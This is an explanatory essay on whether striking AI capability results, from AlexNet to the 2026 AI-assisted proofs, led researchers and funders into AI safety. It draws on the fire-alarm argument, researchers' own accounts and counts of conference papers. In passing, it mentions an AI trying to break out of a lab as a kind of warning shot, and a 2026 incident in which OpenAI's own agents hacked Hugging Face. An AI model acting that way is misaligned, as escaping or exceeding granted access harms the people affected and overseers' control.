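# Do impressive AI results draw people and money into AI safety?

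## What a wake-up effect is, and which AI results are said to have had one

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it), evaluation (testing what it can do) and governance (the rules and institutions around it). According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology, the field in 2012 consisted of a few small institutes with close ties to transhumanism. By the end of 2023 it had large funders and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over the same years, AI systems repeatedly did things that experts had not expected so soon, and some of the people who now work on safety or fund it say that one of those surprises led them to the field.

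A wake-up effect is a change in researchers' or funders' attention, beliefs or commitments that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without a particular AI result. "Result" here means a capability result, which is a published paper, product or demonstration showing that an AI system can do something it could not do before.

An AI result can easily attract attention without changing what people believe or commit to. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Google reported a spike in American searches for Go rules and a surge in sales of Go boards in Korea. Presumably very few of those buyers went on to do anything about AI.

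An AI result can greatly change what someone believes without changing what they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the body that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first AI safety organisations, in 2000. In *There’s no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that, after AlphaGo, the human brain's general learning ability looked easier to match with standard training methods and a great many chips than he had thought. This did not change his job, because he had already been working on the problem for over fifteen years.

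A commitment is a substantial, lasting investment of time or money, such as a new job, a research programme, a new organisation or a multi-year grant. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. The grant was plainly a commitment, but not necessarily a wake-up effect. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 the same year, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists both events without linking them.

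Harmful incidents and advocacy can also cause wake-up effects. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes capability results from "warning shots", such as an AI trying to break out of a lab. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) A harmful incident, like several in 2026, is direct evidence of danger, whereas a capability result is evidence only that a machine can do something hard, and the reader has to infer the danger. Advocacy includes open letters, Elon Musk's public warnings and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It often appears in the same week as a capability result, or in the same document. As The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* points out, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models on the same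 day in March 2023 that Microsoft researchers submitted a much-discussed paper on GPT-4's abilities. Someone who became worried that week could truthfully name either as the reason.

### The results

The usual candidates, in order of date:

- Autumn 2012, AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights) to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 18.9% of the time, considerably better than the previous best. Most AI researchers had dropped neural networks decades earlier, and the first two years of an annual contest on these photographs had brought only marginal gains, as Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts.
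- December 2013, DeepMind's Atari player. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one program that learned seven video games from nothing but the screen, the score and the available moves, with the same settings for every game. It outplayed a human expert on three of them. Earlier systems had mostly relied on features that people designed by hand. Many researchers had also come to think that the one famous success of this kind, a backgammon program, was a fluke of backgammon.
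- March 2016, AlphaGo. DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, with more than 200 million people watching according to Google DeepMind. The win came a decade earlier than many had predicted, by the account in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*.
- 14 February 2019, GPT-2. OpenAI trained this model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It wrote coherent paragraphs, and it could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way without any training for those tasks, as OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) set out.
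- 2020, GPT-3. A much larger model of the same design, it could pick up a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt. The surprise was how much came from size alone.
- 30 November 2022, ChatGPT. OpenAI put a slightly later model, GPT-3.5, behind a free chat window. Specialists had seen most of the underlying abilities before. The public had not.
- March 2023, GPT-4. It passed professional examinations that earlier models had failed, and some readers took the Microsoft paper to mean that it already was an AGI.
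- 2025, AlphaEvolve. Mathematicians tried this Google DeepMind system on 67 research problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and equalled it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). An expert might have got any one of these in a few months, but not dozens of them across several areas.

The pace increased in 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours,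 at a computing cost of several million dollars. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 results at once.

Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. As late as August,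 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described a failed attempt by Claude to solve the same problem, which led to progress on a related one.

These results surprised different groups of people. ChatGPT astonished the public, but specialists learned little from it. GPT-2 impressed the press and many technologists, but Howard (2019) observed at the time, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, that academic language researchers mostly replied that it was nothing special. It therefore makes little sense to give the wake-up a single date, since a researcher who worked with language models might have had theirs in 2020 and a legislator in 2023.

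### How a result could change someone's work

The most obvious way for an AI result to have a wake-up effect is by shortening people's timelines, meaning their estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most work. Someone who expects that to happen in 2090 can reasonably leave the problem to the next generation. If a milestone then arrives a decade early, they should move their estimate earlier, and they have less reason to wait. This only works on people who were holding back because the date seemed distant. To everyone else, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies, in an argument Yudkowsky repeats, that if astronomers saw an alien fleet due in thirty years, nobody would wait twenty-nine years before thinking about it.

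A result can also make the worry respectable. Some people may already have believed that advanced AI was dangerous but kept quiet because their colleagues thought the subject was for cranks. A striking demonstration makes it easier for them to say so. Their estimates don't have to change, so a survey of timelines would miss this effect.

An impressive result can also draw people into AI safety by giving them a system to experiment on, though this route probably gets the least credit. Before large language models, much alignment work was conceptual. Researchers reasoned about agents that did not exist yet, and scientists who liked running experiments had little to do. GPT-3 could do many things but did not reliably do what its user wanted. Getting a model to do what we mean had been a philosophical worry, but now a graduate student could quickly measure how well a model did this. People could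 come into the field this way without being alarmed about AI.

Finally, AI results can create jobs and funding in safety. Companies hire safety staff because they need their products to behave acceptably, and governments set up safety institutes because voters are worried. A person may join a safety team because it was hiring. This fits the definition of a wake-up effect if the job would not have existed without the result, though it's debatable whether the person "woke up" in the ordinary sense.

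Each of these routes leads just as easily to capability work, the research, engineering and investment that make AI systems more powerful. If timelines are shorter, the rewards of building powerful AI are closer. Respectability helps anyone who wants to found a company to build AGI, a term that would once have embarrassed investors. Researchers can build on the new system as well as test it, and most of the new jobs are not in safety. AlexNet is the clearest example of a result that set off a rush into capability work. By Hsu's account, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before it, and almost all of them did afterwards.

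OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem is a faster example. OpenAI has acknowledged that it took up the problem because of rumours that Alpöge, working with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a Millennium problem with AI. They had not quite solved one, but the rumour alone led OpenAI to commit 10,000 agents and several million dollars. ChatGPT set off the same kind of reaction on a much larger scale, as Microsoft, Google and others rushed out rival products. So a wake-up effect would not by itself show that impressive results are good for safety.

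### The fire-alarm argument

The best-known argument for doubting that any result will wake people up is Yudkowsky's, which predates most of the results. He begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. When three real subjects sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. People in a group hide their alarm while checking whether the others look alarmed, and the others are hiding theirs too.

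A fire alarm gets people out of the building even though, in his view, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. It works by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave, so everybody knows this and knows that everybody else does too. He claims that AI will never provide an equivalent, because although there will be warning signs, people will always be able to dispute them.

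His reasons are partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. He argues that if the people who made these breakthroughs could not predict them, the average researcher can't either. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels with current tools, and frontier work always feels hard.

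Each achievement can also be explained in a way that makes it seem less impressive. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that machines were getting close to general intelligence or that chess was easier than they had thought, and the second conclusion was mostly right. Yudkowsky suspected that AlphaGo was different because its methods were more general, but he admitted that he could not prove it without a thousand Earths on which to observe how soon AGI followed a computer Go champion.

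He also makes a claim in the essay about individuals, which bears more directly on wake-up effects. He writes that in MIRI's early years, people who had donated one year tended to donate again the next, while people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. He expects researchers who promise to take up alignment once AI is closer to keep postponing in the same way. He thinks most people who would respond well to a clear sign have already responded.

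The part about shared agreement has held up well for nine years. Academics shrugged at GPT-2. Expert opinion on what GPT-4 implied for AGI ran from Yudkowsky, who saw a clear sign that it was imminent, to the sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks, as IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse* documented. After the Riemann proof Yudkowsky called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams quotes him and then gives the opposite reading two paragraphs later: perhaps the skill involved does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. (It is also not obvious that anyone had agreed on this canary. Bostrom's book did feature an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but as Williams retells it, that scenario is about where a hard goal could lead and does not set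 a threshold for alarm.)

But a wake-up effect does not require shared agreement. Several hundred researchers could change fields one at a time while their colleagues kept scoffing. Only Yudkowsky's claim about people who say "later" rules that out, and he qualifies it. He grants that some donors did go from doing nothing to doing something, and that a flood of frightening papers might one day make it acceptable to say AGI is ten years away.

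Grace (2021), the founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, disputes the fire alarm metaphor, arguing that alarms don't work that way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the subject surrounded by actors still stayed put. She argues that people usually escape danger because evidence accumulates, discussion spreads and a few individuals accept the embarrassment of speaking early. Being watched slows this process but does not stop it. On her model, concern ratchets upwards, and no single event has to prompt people to act.

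If Yudkowsky is right about individuals, each result should bring a burst of talk but little change in who works on what. If Grace is right, commitments should climb steadily, though they would also do so if the results had no effect and the field grew for other reasons. A strong wake-up effect would appear as jumps in commitment soon after particular results.

### Telling an effect from a trend

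Whether a result caused a change depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The Riemann hypothesis is a rare case that offers some evidence about the counterfactual. When Alpöge made his announcement, mathematicians were already working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If that draft is correct, the hypothesis would have been proved a little later even without the AI proof.

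The simplest substitute is a before-and-after comparison: count something before the result, count it again afterwards, and credit the result with the difference. This can mislead because of confounders, which are other events or trends that could have produced the same change. Computer vision went from almost no neural networks before AlexNet to almost nothing else after it, but other developments had prepared the way. Nvidia had made its graphics chips easy to program for general use in 2007, the huge photograph collection that AlexNet learned from was complete in 2009, and a similar network called DanNet had won four image-recognition contests in 2011. Somebody else would very likely have done what AlexNet did within a few years. Still, DanNet used much the same method on smaller datasets and did not change the field, as Hsu notes, so the impressiveness of AlexNet's result does seem to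 have mattered. A fair guess is that the field would have switched to neural networks anyway and AlexNet made it switch sooner, which is why the definition of a wake-up effect includes the words "or not so soon".

AI safety has messier confounders. The *Timeline of AI safety* attributes some 2017 donations to MIRI to people who got rich on cryptocurrency, and much of the 2021 jump in giving by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to the price of Ethereum. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a large new funder of safety work collapsed with it. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so any comparison of safety funding before and after its release also includes the effect of FTX's collapse.

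The same problem applies to AlphaGo, whose match took place in 2016. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, a prominent open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI followed in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in the same year as the match.

An estimate of a wake-up effect also has to subtract the growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose an invented field has 100 people and has been growing by 25% a year, and two years after a famous result it has 180. Growth at the old rate would have brought it to 156, so only 24 of the 80 additional people are above the trend. If the field had instead been growing by 25 people a year, the expected figure would be 150 and the excess 30. A few years of data are often too little to tell these two histories apart, and a small change in the assumed trend can eliminate the estimated effect. Earlier results may also have contributed to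 the trend, in which case subtracting it removes part of what one wanted to measure.

More results would make a wake-up effect easier to measure, if they came far enough apart. There were about seven big ones between 2012 and 2023, which is too few to average over. In 2026 they came so close together that the months after one were also the months before the next. The time people take to respond also varies, from a minute for a tweet to five years for a doctorate, and staff inside a company may see a model months before the public does.

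Researchers have some partial remedies. They can compare safety with a neighbouring subject that the result should not have affected. They can also show news of a result to a random half of a group and compare the halves, which removes the confounders but usually measures beliefs a few minutes later rather than career changes. Or they can ask people what made them change. Those people can't observe what they would have done without the result either, and they may favour a good story over the truth, but they do know what they were planning to do the month before.

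## What researchers say changed their minds

Several prominent researchers have described what changed their minds about the dangers of AI, some of them many times. The accounts of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio matter most. They did much of the work behind modern neural networks, for which they shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize) with Yann LeCun. For years, both also treated the danger as a problem for later. Their change of mind counts against Yudkowsky's claim that people who say "later" go on saying it.

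### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton most often names PaLM, a language model that he saw inside Google before the public had ChatGPT. PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which had long been Hinton's test of whether a machine understood language. He told Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he was shocked when a machine passed. Until then, he said, he had more or less ignored the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

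In a May 2023 PBS interview, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (Amanpour and Company, 2023), Hinton added two considerations that have less to do with any particular feat. The first was that a chatbot knows thousands of times more than any person, though it has only about a trillion adjustable connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. This suggested to him that the chatbot has a better way of learning. The second was that thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second, while people share knowledge by talking, at hundreds of bits a second. He had become convinced that this was important only a couple of months earlier. He also cited GPT-4 that month. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that it far exceeded any person in general knowledge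 and could already do simple reasoning.

So Hinton was only partly reacting to capability results. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he explained that the argument about copying came out of his research on running language models on low-power analogue hardware. He might have reached that part of his conclusion without being surprised by anything, though he probably would not have been trying to run language models on new hardware if they had not been impressive. He also said in the interview that he had a "eureka month or two" rather than a single moment.

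His departure from Google in the spring of 2023 is weaker evidence of a wake-up effect than it looks, because he would probably have left at around that time anyway. According to the PBS programme's listing, he quit to speak freely. At a conference that May, according to MIT Sloan, he attributed the decision partly to his age and partly to his change of mind. A year later he told an oral-history project at the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left because he was old, and had used the opportunity to warn people. In the 2025 interview he said that he was 75, was making more mistakes when he programmed and wanted to retire. He said that only the precise timing had to do with speaking freely, because he wanted to talk about AI safety at a conference. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety.

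His actions in retirement are better evidence. By 2025 he described warning people about AI as his main mission, and was still giving interviews about it in June 2026. He gave up less than a younger researcher would by changing careers, but three years of this work is more than passing attention. He did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause because he thought a pause was unrealistic. He wanted the share of money going into safety to rise from about 1% to something like half.

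In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in the week he received his Nobel Prize, Hinton said he did not start sooner because he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and could wait. By then he saw a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within about five to twenty years. He said most people don't think about the problem until it gets close.

### Yoshua Bengio

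Bengio wrote *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* in 2023, while he was still changing his mind, which makes it more useful than most such accounts. It begins well before ChatGPT, when he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his work, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

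When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was more and more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. Then GPT-4 made visible progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent almost a decade trying to add to neural networks. He had argued in his papers that such systems lacked some essential ingredient, but GPT-4 had probably improved through more computing power, longer training and better data, with no fundamental change of design.

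Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. All this led him to cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His case closely matches the timelines route from the previous section, except that part of his evidence was his own research in progress. Someone who had seen only ChatGPT and GPT-4 had less reason to change their estimate so much.

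Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, began reading more of the safety literature, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026) quotes him as saying that he couldn't just go on with his usual research. He now works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to reason about what is true without having goals of its own, and has set up a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. By January 2026 he was more hopeful. He told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem.

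Bengio's earlier views are unusually well documented because one of his students, David Krueger, had been arguing with him about AI risk since the mid-2010s. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, recalls Bengio blaming such worries on people reading too much science fiction, and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. One email thread on the subject ran to 66 replies, 11 from Bengio. In the series' second part, Krueger says that Bengio soon softened and came to call it a valid concern that a few people should probably think about, though there were more pressing problems.

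Years of argument from Krueger, Russell and others changed Bengio's opinion but not his research. He changed the direction of his research within months of ChatGPT's release. That sequence is about the best evidence of causation that testimony can give. The earlier arguments were still useful, because they had given him a reason to care about how soon human-level AI would arrive. He thanks Krueger, among others, at the end of his essay.

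### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* drew many people into AI. He grew up with computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program, and he expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. When Kim interviewed him about the book in 2023, in *Doug Hofstadter*, he spent much of the conversation on how that belief had collapsed. When asked how soon machines would overtake people, he said part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

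Hofstadter named a long series of results, including Deep Blue's chess victory, the Go programs, machine translation, and then systems that answered hard questions and even wrote poetry. He knew the systems had weaknesses, and had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, which is false because n = 1 gives 4. He was frightened despite such nonsense, which he thought was becoming rarer. Bengio had at first taken such failures as a sign that the technology still had far to go.

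Hofstadter's fear of AI began before ChatGPT. Before the large chatbots, he had told Quartz's *Q&A* that existing AI was not intelligent at all, and he had criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public. But *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post by the essayist Gwern, notes that he had been voicing similar fears in private since at least 2014. He had also told a room of Google engineers, years before ChatGPT, that he was terrified. So some of his apparent change of belief in 2023 was a private worry that had grown and become public.

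Hofstadter told Kim that he thought about the danger practically every day and that it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time. When Kim asked what brought him joy, he said "not much", apart from friends and their wordplay. His beliefs had changed at least as much as Bengio's, but he did not mention any new research, organisation or campaign.

### David Krueger's history of the field

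Krueger's series is also the most detailed recollection of how AI researchers in general came to take the subject seriously. It starts in late 2012, when he was giving up on a career as a musician and watched Hinton's online course on neural networks. AlexNet impressed him, but he was more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time, because it made up plausible new words even though its text was incoherent. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and now it looked like a couple of decades. By the end of the afternoon he knew he had to join a deep learning group. He already feared that people would replace themselves with AI, and the shorter timeline was enough to make him act. He believes he was the second person to enter AI largely out of concern about human extinction.

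(AlexNet had no such effect on Hinton, who had helped to build it.)

Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry about AI. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the subject famous the next year, they argued about it largely because the press coverage annoyed them. By 2016, people had stopped mocking the idea and become polite about it. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

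He was always surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offers the kind of foundational puzzle that scientists usually love. Interest surged in 2020, which he attributes to alignment becoming useful. GPT-3 and similar models clearly had abilities that only skilled users could draw out, so methods for getting a model to do what people wanted became commercially valuable. For a while, students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had that conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. Within a few years, the field had accepted alignment as a core technical problem. Most of the newcomers did not seriously engage with the risk of extinction, and they usually thought that alignment was obviously a problem but not an existential one.

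By his account, serious worry among established researchers came later. He began to notice it in 2021, and it intensified in 2022. Professors with at least as many years in the field told him they feared human extinction and asked what they should do about it. They were alarmed at how well the language models worked. Not everyone was worried, and people often hinted at the subject first to see how he would react. In 2023 he initiated the Statement on AI Risk, a public warning signed by leading researchers. He also spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, which he left in early 2024, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

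If Krueger is right, GPT-3 brought people into alignment mainly by giving them something useful to fix, and the fear came later, but still before ChatGPT. Hinton's experience with PaLM fits this. Any comparison that starts in November 2022 will therefore count some of these people as having been worried all along. Krueger also told Canada's parliament that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it, so part of what he saw in 2021 and 2022 may have been people admitting to a worry they already had.

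An article from the time supports some of this. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) wrote that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. But he also wrote, in April 2023, that many researchers were still playing down the danger, and he asked why more experts weren't speaking up. In 2026 he remembers that the sceptics had lost conviction by 2022. The two accounts could both be true, but they differ in emphasis. He was also poorly placed to judge how common the worry was, because a frightened professor would naturally seek out the colleague who had been voicing it for years.

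### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed no one, so in a sense he won the argument. Years later, in 2025, he wrote that he had been "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do harm, and the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had the better case.

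Staff and researchers also voiced a good deal of worry in 2026, but it is harder to trace to capability results. NPR published Huo's (2026) *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* on 12 September, four days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution. The researchers Huo spoke to said the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. The events that had caught public attention were a resignation at Anthropic and a hack by OpenAI's own agents of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Any alarm the hack caused was a response to a harmful incident, not to a capability result.

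Mathematicians had more reason than most to be startled by AI results in 2026. But the Riemann proof was only two weeks old in early December, so a mathematician who decided to move into AI safety because of it would probably not have had time to resign or write about the decision. Bengio took months to publish his account, and Krueger took about six years to publish his recollection of 2020.

### Researchers who were not moved

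LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has seen the same systems, but he has said that he does not think today's AI poses catastrophic risks, as Fortune noted in 2026. In the 2025 interview, Hinton, a friend, says LeCun believes that people will stay in control because they build these systems and will build them to be obedient. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, LeCun and Bengio disagree about how soon the danger could arrive and whether industry can contain it, though Bengio says they agree that the danger is possible.

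LeCun can therefore accept that ChatGPT was impressive without being alarmed by it. A capability result alarms only people who already suspect that more capable systems will be harder to control, and it can delight people who expect engineers to solve the control problem as they develop those systems.

Others have not worried because they thought the danger was remote. In the mid-2010s Andrew Ng, another leading deep learning researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. AlexNet had already appeared by then and had not changed his view. Hinton and Bengio reasoned in much the same way until the language models arrived, so a new result may change the minds of researchers who think this way more easily than it would change LeCun's.

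The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, shares Hinton's concern. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he went through the interview line by line and concluded that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake.

People's interests may help to explain who was slow to consider the risk, but they don't settle who is right about it. GZERO Media suggests that executives like LeCun, then at Meta, may have played down the risk. Krueger says the three Turing winners' approach had just begun to succeed around 2014, after decades as the underdog, and none of them wanted to hear that this might be bad news. But Krueger has an interest too, since he spent over a decade being told he was wrong.

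### How far to trust the accounts

Journalists have made some of these stories more dramatic. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else, and had only been trying to describe how emotionally hard it was to question the value of his research.

The researchers have also simplified their stories. In his 2023 essay, Bengio's concern grows gradually over a winter and a spring, and he attributes much of it to a revised forecast. In a later talk, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI and a Safer Path*, he describes a single scene in January 2023, in which he plays with ChatGPT while his grandson plays with old toys. By 2026 he was telling the World Economic Forum's interviewers mostly about his fears for the boy's future. The grandson is in the 2023 essay too, so the versions are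 consistent, but the emphasis has moved from the forecast to the child. Hinton gave several reasons in 2023. In June 2026, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said it had been a combination of two, the first being chatbots that understood jokes.

Krueger kept some of his old emails, so his recollections can be checked against them. In the thread with Bengio, he told his colleagues that the study of AI risk was rapidly becoming a reputable scientific field. In 2026 he remembers that virtually everyone he talked to about the subject at first called him crazy or a fear-monger. He may have sounded more optimistic in the email than he felt, but the email and the memoir still give quite different pictures of the mid-2010s.

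The accounts are not independent either. Krueger learned about neural networks from Hinton's course and then studied under Bengio. Bengio says a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 explained why digital minds would outdo biological ones. Hofstadter told Kim about an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Because these four people had influenced one another, their changes of mind are weaker evidence than those of four strangers would be. Their influence on one another also fits Grace's picture of how concern spreads.

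Still, Bengio's account is enough to show that a capability result can turn an eminent researcher's work towards safety. He already knew the argument but had treated it as a concern for later. The result changed his estimate of how soon it would matter, and the argument then applied to him.

However many such cases there are, they can't show how common it is to change course, because the people who do are the ones who get asked about it. A researcher who tried ChatGPT and then went back to computer vision doesn't get interviewed about that decision. The three Turing Award winners are a partial exception, because journalists would have wanted their opinions either way. Two of them changed their minds about the danger and one did not, but in a group of three, one different decision would have reduced the share from two-thirds to one-third.

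## Counts of safety papers before and after ChatGPT

Unlike a set of interviews, a count of papers includes researchers who did not change course as well as those who did. Machine learning suits such a count because many of its researchers publish their main work at a few large annual conferences. Three of the leading ones are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

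### Two counts of conference papers

A public tracker that went online in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and everything else. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class, which covers misalignment and the safety of the most capable systems.

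| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The early rows contain so few papers that a handful of decisions about borderline papers would change the counts a lot. The change from 2023 to 2024 is much too big to be explained by a handful of such decisions.

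The number of safety papers rose by 269 from 2023 to 2024, and only about 35 of those came from the conferences getting larger. Safety made up 101 of 6,619 papers in 2023, and the same share of the 8,905 papers in 2024 would have been about 136. The actual count was 370, so about 234 of the additional papers reflect a higher share.

Assuming a constant share makes the excess look larger, though, because the share was already rising. It grew by a factor of about 1.6 from 2022 to 2023. Growth at the same rate the next year would have brought it to 2.4%, or about 216 papers, which leaves an excess of 154. If the share had instead risen by the same number of percentage points as the year before, the excess would be about 184. The size of the excess depends on the trend chosen, as it did for the invented field of 100 people, but here every reasonable choice leaves a large excess.

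The share has kept rising since, by 1.9 points in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026, compared with 2.6 in 2024. This looks more like the start of a steep climb than a one-off burst of interest, which would have faded or levelled off. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky's prediction that people would talk without much change in who works on what, or a version of Grace's prediction in which concern ratchets up at an even pace.

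In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted safety papers among 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three, another general AI conference, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. One language model screened all the papers, and a second read the candidates more closely and dropped those that mentioned safety only as a side note. The number of safety papers grew from 34 (0.5% of all papers) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, there would have been about 216 safety papers in 2024, 364 fewer than the actual number. In both counts, this excess makes up 63% of the 2024 safety papers.

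The two counts were likely to agree because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers, both projects used models from the DeepSeek family, and their four classes have nearly the same names. If DeepSeek's models classify safety papers in an odd way, both counts are biased by it.

Silva tested the labels with a model from another family, Gemma 4, which made the same decision as the original model on whether to keep a paper at the first stage 98% of the time. On the harder question of how central safety was to the paper, the two models agreed 85% of the time, though much of that agreement could be chance. One of the researchers then checked the disagreements by hand and, on this question, sided with the original label in 29 of 34 cases. The yearly totals are therefore uncertain, but an error that was the same every year could not have produced a jump.

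A small review provides a check that doesn't depend on DeepSeek or on these conferences. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Most of the studies are journal articles or preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The number of studies grew modestly between 2021 and 2023, then sharply from 2024. That is when the conference counts rose too, although a subject this small could easily have grown for unrelated reasons.

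### Dating the change

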